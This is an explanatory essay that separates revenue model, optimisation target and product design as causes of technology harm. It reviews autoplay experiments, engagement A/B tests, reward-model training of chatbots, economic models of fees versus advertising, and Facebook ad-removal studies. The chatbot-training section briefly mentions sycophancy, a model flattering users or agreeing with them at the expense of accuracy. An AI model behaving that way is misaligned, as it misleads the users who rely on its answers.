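# Business models and engagement optimisation as causes of technology harm

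## Revenue model, optimisation target and product design

Most large social networks are free to use and earn money from advertisers. Streaming services mostly charge a monthly fee, although several now also sell advertising, and AI chatbot companies have tried both. Critics blame these services for lost sleep, compulsive use and worse mental health among teenagers. They often attribute all of these harms to companies profiting from attention and therefore building products that take as much of it as possible.

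That explanation combines three things that can vary separately. The revenue model is how a service earns money, through advertising, subscriptions, payment per use or a mixture. The optimisation target is the quantity that a ranking system, experiment team or training process works to increase. A design feature is a part of the product that users encounter directly, such as infinite scroll, notifications or autoplay, which starts the next video automatically.

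Ilczuk (2026), in *The Harmful Nature of the Attention Economy*, describes a causal chain from revenue model to harm. Users of a free platform give it their attention, which the owner sells to advertisers. The owner therefore designs the platform for long and frequent visits, using known psychological processes such as the pull of unpredictable rewards, and some users are harmed as a result. This account says little about the choice of optimisation target. Engineers cannot work on attention in the abstract, so managers give them a number to raise, and choosing that number is a separate decision. With this link added, the chain runs from revenue model to optimisation target, design feature, user behaviour and harm.

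### Autoplay, link by link

YouTube, a Google subsidiary, sells advertising around its videos, so more viewing gives it more time to show advertisements. In 2012 the company set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016, up from about 175 million, which required growth of 45 to 56 per cent a year. These figures come from internal slides that Lanier (2026), in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, presented to a US Senate subcommittee. Lanier had represented the plaintiff in the first social media addiction case decided by an American jury, and she chose her exhibits to support her argument. By her account, the same presentation listed autoplay among the means of raising daily users and watch time per visit, which is strong evidence that the feature served the target. The evidence linking the target to advertising is weaker. Lanier infers that YouTube wanted more viewing time because it brought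 in advertising revenue, which is a natural reading, but a company funded by subscriptions could have set the same target.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) measured how one product feature affects behaviour. Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes or has turned autoplay off in the settings. Researchers recruited 76 regular viewers in the United States, had a randomly chosen half switch autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, and compared each group's viewing logs with its own previous six months. Relative to the control group, sessions without autoplay were 17.6 minutes shorter, against a usual length of about 56 minutes, and daily viewing was 21 minutes lower, against a baseline of around 50. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because taking part kept Netflix on their minds, so the 21-minute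 difference reflects a smaller increase in the group without autoplay rather than a fall from its usual viewing. The researchers detected no change in the time between sessions.

The evidence is weakest for the last link, from longer viewing to harm. About half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to switch it back on, many of them for convenience, while about a third meant to leave it off. Twenty-one minutes of television is not harmful in itself, so showing harm requires evidence that people lose something they value. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Liao and colleagues, 2021) provides some of this evidence. In its survey of 120 US users, autoplay and recommendations mainly undermined people's sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. The paper connects a lack of control with effects such as lost sleep, but a survey of this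 kind cannot show that autoplay caused anyone to lose sleep.

Netflix is also relevant to the first link in the chain, the revenue model. When the experiment ran in the summer of 2023, Netflix earned most of its revenue from subscriptions, but it had much the same autoplay feature as YouTube. Any effects autoplay has on viewers can therefore occur without advertising.

### Engagement and the A/B test

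Watch time is one measure of engagement, the general term for measured use of a product, which includes time spent, clicks, replies, messages sent and return visits. A related measure, retention, is the share of users or subscribers who remain after a given period. Companies use engagement as a proxy for two things that are harder to measure, future revenue and user satisfaction. It can indicate future revenue because, as Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute point out, what users do is a reliable sign of attention, which is what an advertising company sells. Its use as a proxy for satisfaction is weaker, because it assumes that people use what they like. Cooper and Arnao compare this to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest had been hoping to eat better.

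Many companies ask users whether they are satisfied, but using the answers to guide ranking, the automatic choice and ordering of what a user sees, is difficult in practice. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms. It reports that only a small fraction of users ever see a survey, so a platform has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform put the correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. Most changes to ranking also moved overall satisfaction too little to detect. Data on clicks and minutes of use accumulate within days without a survey.

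That speed matters because companies use A/B tests to make decisions. In these tests, a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) describes a small Netflix test that randomised, each day for about a week, whether each of some 2,000 members received a push notification. A rise in engagement was clear by the fourth day. A team that bases its decision on engagement would send the notifications, even if nobody on the team believed that members should be interrupted more often.

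Companies also test the work of many teams together. In early 2025, Netflix ran a 60-day comparison on 8.6 million subscribers. Some stayed on the existing recommendation system, while the others received every improvement its engineers released during the test. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), these changes were broadly typical of the company's continuing work on recommendations. A mature product is the result of thousands of decisions about such changes, and its character depends a good deal on the metric used to make them.

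Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four ways a platform can use an engagement metric. It can be a goal for the whole company, such as the number of daily users. It can be a goal for one team, which checks its progress over six to twelve months against users who never received its new features. It can decide whether a single feature launches, after a test of one or two weeks. It can also enter the formula that ranks individual items, for instance as the probability of a click. A platform can "maximise engagement" at one of these levels and not at another. The length of a test can also change its result. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of the comparison group. If YouTube had relied on a two-week launch test of watch time, it would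 probably have rejected the change.

### Where a language model gets its target

For a chatbot, which has no feed to rank, the nearest equivalent to the ranking formula is how the company trains the underlying language model. The model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any passage plausibly, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to do so. People write example answers to prompts, or select good answers from another model, and training adjusts the model to imitate them.

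Preference training follows. The model produces two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. People cannot rate millions of answers, so the company uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the standard method, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

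If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and a one-point lead means about a 73 per cent chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The score is a proxy for the judgement of raters, who in turn stand in for the people who will use the product.

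The training signal is the information that determines which outputs a model learns to produce more often. Staff choose the raters and write the guidelines they follow. They may replace some raters with another AI model or with automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. They may also use data on user behaviour, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button or whether someone returned the next day. A rater instructed to reward accuracy and a user who has just enjoyed a compliment can prefer different answers to the same question, which is why people worry about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The subscription price is not part of the training signal, so if the revenue model affects how a chatbot behaves, it does so through the people who choose the signal and the A/B tests that help them decide which version to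 release.

### Where critics and companies place the cause

Shoshana Zuboff's *You Are the Object of a Secret Extraction Operation*, a *New York Times* essay of November 2021, traces social harms to the business model of Google and Facebook, which she calls surveillance capitalism. She defines this as the secret extraction of personal data to predict and steer behaviour, and argues that the harms will persist "unless we outlaw their foundational economic causes". She considers "engagement" a euphemism for extraction, so a subscription service that kept collecting the data would not satisfy her.

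Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, objected to the "resale of human attention" to advertisers, which he thought drew media towards the lurid and outrageous. In a talk recorded in the Shorenstein Center's *Tim Wu* (2016), his remedy was to "suck it up and pay for more stuff". By the winter of 2025–26, in Columbia Magazine's *How Corporations Trap Us Inside ‘Convenience Cocoons’*, he was also worried about AI friends and lovers that companies design "for the purpose of extracting money or data", a danger that paying does not obviously remove. Tristan Harris, once a design ethicist at Google, focuses more on advertising. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that attention is finite and "the advertising business model always wants more", which leads to "a race to the bottom of the brain stem".

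Product-liability lawyers rely less on the revenue model, because a defective-design claim depends on whether the product is unreasonably dangerous, however its maker earns money. Lanier does mention revenue, telling senators that "attention means advertising revenue", but the legislation she asks for would regulate recommendation systems, autoplay, infinite scroll and the timing of notifications. Lawyers have made the same argument against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. "The deception is by design," said Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project. Since lawyers apply the argument to both video feeds and chatbots, it can hardly depend on how either product makes money.

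Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what people see, focus on the metric. In the workshop paper they wrote with Cunningham, Jonathan Stray and Smitha Milli argue for adding other signals to predicted engagement, especially quality scores and surveys about individual posts. They don't go as far as saying that the engagement metric causes harm, but they report that many platform staff had seen engagement and quality conflict, and that giving weight to quality often raises long-term retention. If so, an advertising company could improve its ranking without changing its revenue model, contrary to what Zuboff's account would suggest. Cooper and Arnao doubt that companies will do much of this unprompted, because weak competition gives them little reason to.

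Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, disputes the last step in the causal chain, from product to harm. *Stop blaming the phone*, from the UCI School of Social Ecology, reports a talk in which she said that her studies, which follow teenagers over time, had not identified social media as an important cause of their psychological problems. She gives far more weight to the mental health of the adults who care for them. Contributors to the World Happiness Report (2026), however, conclude that social media is not safe for adolescents. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sides with the sceptics. A spokesperson told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the mental health of teenagers is "profoundly complex" and that no one app can be held to account for it. Odgers does not defend the companies and wants to tax them. Her findings concern social media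 use as a whole, so they leave open whether a particular feature or optimisation target harms some people.

### Comparisons that could separate the accounts

An advertising company with an engagement target and an autoplaying feed fits the first three accounts equally well. The accounts differ on what would happen if one of those three elements changed and the other two stayed the same.

Suppose a company changes its revenue model but keeps the design of its app. If the design causes the harm, users should fare no better. If the revenue model is the root cause, they should fare better, at least once the company has had time to act on its new incentives. That condition is a real difficulty, because selling an ad-free version to a minority removes the advertisements they see, but engineers keep tuning the product for everybody else. A finding of no benefit would therefore be some evidence about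 the effect of advertisements, but little evidence about Zuboff's or Wu's arguments.

Another comparison comes from YouTube, which in 2012 kept advertising as its revenue model but switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time, and let the design follow. The company reported that clicks fell at first and that retention rose in the long run. This suggests that a new target can change what people do even when the revenue model stays the same. The reported results don't show whether users were better off, and watch time is the target that Lanier blames.

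The cleanest way to test the effect of the optimisation target is to change it while keeping the revenue model and product design fixed. A company can rank the feeds of one random group by a different metric and leave the buttons, price and ad load (the share of what a user sees that is advertising) unchanged. With a chatbot, it can train two versions on different signals and offer them through the same interface at the same price. Any difference between the groups then comes from the target. The Netflix autoplay experiment isolated the effect of design in a similar way, changing one feature while keeping the fee and the recommendation system the same.

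Answering Odgers also requires a measure of harm, and minutes of use are not an adequate one. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically moved broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people differ) over one to six months. They warn against reading this as proof of no effect. A small average can hide a larger effect on a few vulnerable people, and experiments on individual users miss how publishers respond when the ranking changes.

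It is hard to tell whether a revenue model harms users by comparing companies, because the companies also differ in other ways. YouTube and Netflix earn their money differently, but they also differ in who makes the videos and how long the videos are. A company that depends on advertising may well choose its optimisation target and features for that reason, which makes the effects of all three hard to separate. Platforms also attract different users. Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* summarises a talk in which Odgers observes that depressed girls use social media more, though their use does not seem to predict later depression. A platform popular with them would therefore look harmful even if it did no harm. Ilczuk adds that most studies treat a platform as one thing, when people chat, post, browse and play games on it, and likens this to asking whether a lake is bad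 for people without separating the swimmers from the sunbathers. More data of the same kind would not help much. Cunningham and colleagues report that even platforms, which have detailed records of their own users, struggle to remove the bias from unobserved differences between people when they estimate, without an experiment, which ranking weights keep users coming back.

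## What economic models predict when fees replace advertising

In an economic model, a researcher can change only where a company's money comes from and hold its users, content and desire for profit fixed, which isn't possible when comparing real companies. But the model's prediction depends on assumptions about users, and small changes to those assumptions can reverse it.

*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) gives the simplest argument for fees. The argument depends on a difference between how long people spend on a platform and how much they would pay for it.

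### Minutes and willingness to pay

Let q be the time a user spends on content and h the share of that content that is harmful. Let a be the ad load, measured here as advertising time per minute of content, and w the value of a minute of the user's time elsewhere. If u(q, h) is the user's enjoyment, the user chooses q to get the highest possible net value:

v(h, a) = max over q of [u(q, h) − w(1 + a)q].

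The user stops when the enjoyment from one more minute no longer covers its cost, w(1 + a). Harmful content lowers total enjoyment but makes the user more inclined to stay another minute. For example, a thread of insulting comments can spoil a reader's evening even though each insult makes them want to see the reply.

Suppose a small increase in h adds k to the enjoyment of the next minute and takes d from total enjoyment, while s is the rate at which the appeal of another minute fades with time. Then

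dq/dh = k/s and dv/dh = −d.

Time spent goes up and net value goes down. The change in q does not appear in the second expression because the user had already chosen the best q, so a small move away from it barely changes v.

An advertising company's revenue is the price of an advertisement multiplied by the number shown per minute and by the total minutes users spend on the service. Harmful content is profitable for the company if it adds more minutes from users who stay than it loses from users who quit. A subscription company charges a fixed fee, which people pay only if the service is worth at least that much to them. Harmful content forces this company to cut its fee or lose subscribers, and the extra minutes earn it nothing, so it filters the content out. This result holds only if users correctly judge what the service is worth to them, that value doesn't depend on what other people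 do, and the company earns nothing from advertising.

In a hypothetical example, a user spends 60 minutes a day on a service without harmful content and values a month of it at $10. With harmful content, she spends 75 minutes a day and values the month at $8. Advertising earns $0.002 for each minute she uses the service in a 30-day month, while a subscription fee equals the value she places on the month.

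| Monthly revenue from one user | Harmless version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising only | $3.60 | $4.50 |
| Fee, if she judges the value correctly | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| Fee, if she thinks the harmful version is worth $11 | $10.00 | $11.00 |
| Fee and advertising, if she judges correctly | $13.60 | $12.50 |

The advertising company chooses the harmful version and the subscription company chooses the harmless one, as long as the user judges correctly. But she may still prefer the advertising version, because it is free and leaves her $8 ahead, less the annoyance of the advertisements, while the subscription charges her $10 for something worth $10 to her and leaves her with no gain. Real companies cannot charge each person exactly what the service is worth to them, so subscribers keep some of the benefit. Even so, a fee can improve the content and still leave users worse off.

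Some evidence supports both halves of the argument. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, hid toxic posts from users, time spent and advertising impressions fell. The effect on willingness to pay is harder to observe on social networks, since few charge. Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, studied it at a large European newspaper that sold advertising as well as subscriptions costing about $35 a month. They followed registered readers for 40 weeks and classed an article as polarising if it took one political side or used emotional us-against-them language. To separate the articles' effect from readers' tastes, they used weeks when the paper happened to publish more polarising pieces on the topics a reader usually followed.

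Readers spent more time on the site in those weeks, but subscriptions did not rise. Around a national election, polarising articles reduced new subscriptions and increased cancellations among readers in that country, relative to readers in a neighbouring country that shared the language but had no election. Yan and Miller estimate that one extra click on an emotionally divisive article during the election cut the weekly chance of subscribing by about 1.6 percentage points. The average chance was only 0.63 per cent, so the estimate cannot describe a typical reader, and its direction is more credible than its size. A newspaper of record is also a favourable case for the theory, because it attracts people who want balanced coverage and its readers don't need their friends to subscribe.

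### Users who misjudge the harm

In the table's third row, the user believes the harmful version is worth $11 when it is worth $8. The subscription company earns more by selling her the harmful version, and she loses $3 a month. The harmful version earns the company more whenever she overestimates its value by more than $2.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that the problem doesn't come only from a platform's incentives, because platforms infer what users want from what they do. A subscription company that wanted to please its customers could see that they spent 75 minutes on the harmful version and 60 on the other, and mistakenly conclude that the harmful version was better.

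The best evidence on how far people's use departs from their own wishes comes from a 2020 experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their Android phones to record use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour it cut from its use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which suggests that use is habit-forming.

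To measure self-control, Allcott and colleagues let another random group set daily time limits that, in most cases, they could not immediately override. Although nobody paid them to do so, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and participants would on average give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. The researchers used these results in a model of habit and temptation, and estimated that people without self-control problems would use the apps 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent, less. The 22-minute fall was measured directly, but the 48-minute estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as linear demand.

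*Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The brief puts the cost to users at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of what individual platforms are worth to their users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Most people could therefore still gain from social media despite overuse on this scale. The participants were volunteers, studied when the pandemic had just begun and short videos were much less common than they are now.

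The argument for fees can still hold when people lack self-control. Someone who knows that she will scroll for longer than she wants can allow for it when she decides whether to subscribe, and will offer $8. The fee fails if she doesn't foresee the problem, and the evidence on foresight is mixed. Participants in the control group underestimated their future use by only 6 minutes a day, about 4 per cent, but the experiment did not ask them to predict how they would feel about that use afterwards. Participants also acted as if they were ignoring habit formation. People who were told three weeks ahead that they would be paid to cut down had a reason to start early and weaken the habit, yet their early reduction was at most about 12 per cent of what the model predicts for people who take habits fully into account. Someone who behaves like this could accept a cheap trial month without considering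 how hard it will be to cancel.

Allcott and colleagues distinguish engaging features, which people would choose in advance to have more of, from addictive ones, which they would choose in advance to restrict. Both increase the time people spend on a product. People decide in advance whether to subscribe, which should favour engaging features, but they are deciding on the whole product, so an addictive feature can remain in a service they otherwise like.

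### Networks that are costly to leave

In *A Model of Harmful yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, an online appendix to the 2024 paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski drop the assumption that users don't care what others do. If harmful content makes people post and reply more, the extra activity can make the network more valuable to everyone on it. Suppose this adds $3 a month to the value of the harmful version in the example. A user would then pay $11 for it without making any mistake, and the subscription company would choose that version. For this to happen in the model, harmful content must raise total activity, and the company must have many subscribers who are not very sensitive to price.

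People may also pay for a network because being outside it is unpleasant. The most someone will pay is the difference in value between being on the platform and being off it while everyone else stays. Compared with a world without the platform, a student might be $2 a month worse off using it and $10 a month worse off if she were the only person not using it. She would then pay up to $8 a month for a service she wishes did not exist, and the fee would not show that the platform had left her $2 worse off.

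Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to measure both quantities among more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks, under rules that made it best to answer honestly. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the same university, which they said would happen if they recruited two-thirds of the students there. On average, TikTok users were willing to pay $24 for this and Instagram users $6. The same procedure gave a large positive value for navigation apps, which people have little social reason to use.

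Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) also report in *Product market traps in social media* that 83 per cent of the students who did not use TikTok would pay something to have it switched off on campus. Among users who wanted their platform gone, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok. The results for TikTok are less consistent than those for Instagram. In the payment exercise, 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform's existence, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. About half of the students who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study, so the dollar figures may not hold for students in general. The finding that people value a platform much less when everyone can leave together is more secure, because it comes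 from comparing the same people's answers.

A company in this position can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which marks messages from Android phones with green bubbles. Apple gains from selling more phones rather than from advertising. UNSW Business School's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* describes a related model by Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton. In it, people who gain status from a network join early, and the pressure to keep up with them draws in others who dislike the network. Features that intensify the competition for status, such as public counts of likes and followers, enlarge the network while harming its members. A small tax on use may not break up such a network, because one person leaving doesn't make it easier for anyone else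 to leave. The same is presumably true of a modest subscription fee.

### What a rival changes

If an advertising company fills its feed with harmful content, a rival could win customers by offering a better feed. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility in a model where a dominant platform and a smaller competitor each choose how much harmful content to show. Rational users consider the harm when choosing which platform to join, while naive users ignore it. All users prefer the dominant platform if the content is equally harmful on both.

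Harmful content earns the dominant company more from each user but may drive away rational users. If there are many rational users, the company shows less of it to keep them. If there are few, it lets them leave and shows naive users as much harmful content as it can. Rational users who switch gain nothing, because the competitor knows they have no better option and can make its own feed worse until joining is barely worthwhile. A policy that makes switching easier can therefore increase harm by prompting rational users to leave, which removes the dominant company's reason to limit harmful content.

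Neither company in this model charges a fee. The reasoning is still relevant to the hope that competition from a paid network will make a free one less harmful, because the people who leave for a paid service are likely to be those most aware of the harm. Banchio and colleagues find that competition helps when enough users are rational, so their result, like the $11 example, depends on how many people foresee the harm.

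### Advertising and fees together

Many services now collect both fees and advertising revenue. In the last row of the table, a company that does so still prefers the harmless version, because the harmful one brings in $0.90 more from advertising but loses $2 in fees. If advertising earned more than about $0.0044 a minute, the 450 extra minutes a month would be worth more than the lost $2, and the company would prefer the harmful version. A rise in advertising prices can therefore lead a company to switch to the harmful version without changing its revenue model.

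Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, reach a similar conclusion about investment in quality. They model a company with no rivals that offers several plans to people who differ in how much they care about good content and how much they dislike advertisements. When advertising becomes more profitable, the company wants to give more content to people on its cheap or free plans. This makes those plans more attractive to the customers who pay the most, so the company must lower its premium price to keep them. The better the content, the more it must lower the price, so it has less reason to improve the content. Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim note that an earlier model by Choi and Jeon gave the opposite result for companies with mixed revenue, because it treated all consumers as alike and did not allow for a menu of plans.

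Not all models favour subscriptions on content. In *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), a subscription platform removes content in fewer circumstances than an advertising platform. When it does remove content, it is stricter, because it can recover the benefit through a higher fee.

In the model in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025), the advertisements themselves cause the harm. Everyone who joins the platform spends the same fixed time on it, so the company has no reason to make its content more compulsive. Users see advertisements for a product that suits only some of them. The advertisements carry real information, but naive users underestimate how often an unsuitable product will look suitable.

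Suppose a product suits half of all users, and its advertisement appeals to 80 per cent of those people and 40 per cent of the rest. A sophisticated user who finds the advertisement appealing puts the chance that the product is suitable at 67 per cent. A naive user, who thinks the advertisement appeals to only 10 per cent of the people the product doesn't suit, puts it at 89 per cent. Users who find the advertisement unappealing lower their estimates. Among sophisticated users the increases and decreases cancel out, so the average stays at 50 per cent, but among naive users it rises to about 61 per cent. Naive users therefore buy too much, and the seller raises its price for everyone, including sophisticated users.

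Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that naive users and other users both do worse under advertising than under subscription, provided that the naive users are naive enough. Offering both plans makes the problem worse, because the company can steer naive users into a plan full of advertisements and charge the others for a plan without them. Competition between platforms doesn't solve it, because naive users overvalue the advertisements and don't look for a platform with fewer. If this theory is right, removing advertisements would help people even if the feed stayed as compulsive as before. But someone who bought an ad-free plan would still pay the higher product price, so an experiment that removed advertisements for only a few people would miss part of the benefit.

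Acemoglu and colleagues disagree with Banchio and colleagues about where the harm arises. Both papers cite a long Facebook experiment in which advertisements bothered users little. Banchio and colleagues take this as a sign that the harm lies in the content and the time people spend on it. Acemoglu and colleagues think the main harm may arise in the wider market, where users would not notice it.

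### Paying for a language model

Every answer from a language model costs money to produce, so a company selling access has to decide how good a service to give each group of customers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopoly that sets the quality, advertising and price of each plan. It assumes that advertisements make answers less useful, perhaps by steering recommendations or making people reluctant to share details, and that better answers make the advertising more valuable.

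Advertising then pays for a useful service for some people who would get none if the company relied on subscriptions alone. Other customers are worse off, because the company makes its middle plans worse than they would be without advertising. This leaves premium subscribers with a poorer alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues find that in some cases a moderate limit on advertising is better for consumers as a whole than either a ban or no limit, because it reduces the interference while leaving some of the revenue that pays for the answers.

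*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides, for each question, whether to attach an advertisement to its answer. An advertisement earns money immediately, but leaving it out improves the chance that the user returns and eventually subscribes. The company should show the advertisement only if the immediate revenue exceeds that future value. Competition pushes the company towards ad-free answers, whereas in Banchio and colleagues' model a rival can make things worse. The results differ because Zhang, Jiao and colleagues assume that users notice advertisements and leave because of them, while Banchio and colleagues assume that naive users do not notice harmful content.

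Neither model lets the company make its answers more flattering or habit-forming, so they don't test whether subscriptions would discourage it from doing so. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a subscription business does have a reason to want engagement, because people subscribe only after enough experience with ad-free answers. Once they subscribe, the incentive reverses, because they pay a fixed price and each further answer adds to the company's computing costs. In the basic version of the model, subscribers never cancel, so the company, unlike a real subscription business, doesn't have to keep them happy.

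## Facebook with the advertisements removed

Whether people are better off paying for a service or using a free one with advertisements depends partly on how much they mind the advertisements. Two groups of researchers measured this by removing advertisements for some Facebook users but not others. Since November 2023, Meta has sold Europeans a version of Facebook and Instagram without advertisements.

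### Hiding or swapping the advertisements

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, treat advertising as a price that people pay in attention and ask how strongly they react when it changes. They recruited 1,810 American adults who used Facebook mainly in Chrome, and gave each a $21 gift card for installing a browser extension and answering two surveys. Recruiting through Facebook advertisements excluded anyone who already blocked them. The extension recorded six weeks of ordinary use, then altered the advertisements until about the nineteenth week. The researchers had registered the first six weeks of altered advertisements in advance as the period for their main test.

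The extension hid nearly all advertisements for 413 users, while a control group of 414 saw their usual feed. For another 538, it swapped most advertisements for ones that Facebook had chosen for somebody else, which kept the number the same but made the targeting worse. Nobody could comment on or share a swapped advertisement, so for the 445 people in a second control group, the extension replaced each advertisement with itself, which imposed the same restriction without changing the targeting. The extension did not change ordinary posts. It ran the same detection routines in all four groups, so slower loading could not explain a difference between them.

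Before the experiment, advertisements made up about 13 per cent of the average user's feed. Hiding them cut the ad load users saw by 82 per cent, although Facebook's system kept supplying as many as before.

| Outcome | Advertisements hidden | Advertisements swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Active time, six weeks | Up 0.65 minutes a day (6%), not statistically significant | No clear change |
| Active time, 19 weeks | Up 0.57 minutes a day | Down 1.7 minutes a day (13%) |
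| Posts and comments seen, six weeks | Up 5.6 a day (9%) | No clear change |
| Posts and comments seen, 19 weeks | Small increase | Down 9.4 a day (13%) |
| Payment asked to leave Facebook for four weeks | No clear change | No clear change |

The extra 0.65 minutes came on top of roughly 11 minutes of desktop use a day. A few very heavy users make this estimate imprecise. When the researchers reduced the influence of those users, the increase became statistically significant and reached about 1.6 minutes a day over the longer period. The extra time did not consistently come from X, Reddit or YouTube.

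Dividing the 6 per cent rise in time by the 82 per cent fall in ad load gives an elasticity of about −0.07, or −0.16 with the adjustment for heavy users. At the first figure, showing people 10 per cent more advertising per item would reduce their time on Facebook by about 0.7 per cent, so they would still see about 9 per cent more advertisements in total. The FTC (2025), the American competition regulator, similarly told the court in an antitrust case against Meta, which it later lost, that Meta had tripled the number of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in the United States without a material reduction in use. The regulator was arguing its own side, but the experiment makes the claim plausible.

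Swapping the advertisements had a larger effect than hiding them, but the effect took longer to appear. Well-matched advertisements seem to bother people little, and may even interest them, while irrelevant ones gradually put them off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that users slowly revise their expectations of the service as they see more irrelevant advertisements. The second survey came at the end of the six weeks, before the fall in use had become clear, so it could have missed a later fall in how much these users valued Facebook.

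The valuation results are also weak for the group whose advertisements were removed by the browser extension. The sample was too small for a precise estimate, and the extension worked only on desktop. Participants who also used Facebook on a phone still saw advertisements there, which would dilute any effect on how much they valued the whole service.

### Nine years without advertisements in the feed

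A much larger experiment avoids both problems. In 2013, Facebook began keeping advertisements out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5 per cent of its users, on phones as well as computers. Users stay in the same group for as long as they have their account. Those in the ad-free group may still see a few advertisements elsewhere on the site, such as banners on the desktop version.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,083 people from this group and from ordinary users in 13 countries in the spring of 2022. They offered each person one of nine amounts, from $5 to $100, to deactivate Facebook for a month. Some of those who accepted later received a real offer, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Because the amounts varied at random, the researchers could estimate the amount that half of each group would refuse.

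That sum was $31.95 a month for people without advertisements and $31.04 for people with them. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from $1.25 less to $3.06 more for ad-free users, so the median user is unlikely to benefit greatly from removing the advertisements. The researchers also found no significant difference when they separated users by region, how long they had been on Facebook or how much time they spent there.

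Users who saw advertisements spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook than the ad-free group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that advertisements may send people to other websites or take the place of posts that would have kept them on the site longer, but they can't separate these explanations with their data. If the main harm of Facebook is that people spend too long on it, removing the advertisements makes that harm slightly worse.

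Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta and held a financial interest in it, and a fifth had worked there during the research. An outside team could not have run this experiment without Meta's cooperation. The extension study did not need that cooperation, and its similar results make it harder to attribute the finding to the company's involvement.

People who hated the advertisements may have left Facebook before 2022, in which case the survey missed them. The researchers found little sign of this. Users with advertisements had, if anything, been on Facebook slightly longer. Only 2 to 3 per cent of people who saw the invitation completed the survey, but weighting the responses to correct for who took part made little difference to the result.

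Neither team reported effects on sleep, mood or mental health. The payment someone asks for leaving Facebook is a poor measure of these effects, because it partly reflects the dislike of being left out that Bursztyn and colleagues found with TikTok and Instagram. That dislike should be about the same with or without advertisements, so it largely cancels out when the researchers compare the two groups.

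### Simulating a subscription

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also used their results to simulate what would happen if Facebook charged a fee, comparing three versions of the service. The first earns its money from advertising, as Facebook does now. The second shows no advertisements and charges everyone the same monthly fee, set at the most profitable level. The third lets users choose between the two. The researchers used the experiment to estimate how fewer or less relevant advertisements would change the time each participant spent on Facebook and how much they valued it. Their model also makes Facebook less valuable to users as other people leave, using data from the Instagram study by Bursztyn and colleagues.

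The difficult step was estimating what people would pay to keep Facebook. The survey had asked how much they would have to be paid to give it up, but people typically name far larger sums for giving something up than for acquiring it. Following earlier survey research by Cass Sunstein, the team multiplied the answers by 0.05. On this assumption, someone who wanted $40 to leave Facebook would pay $2 to keep it.

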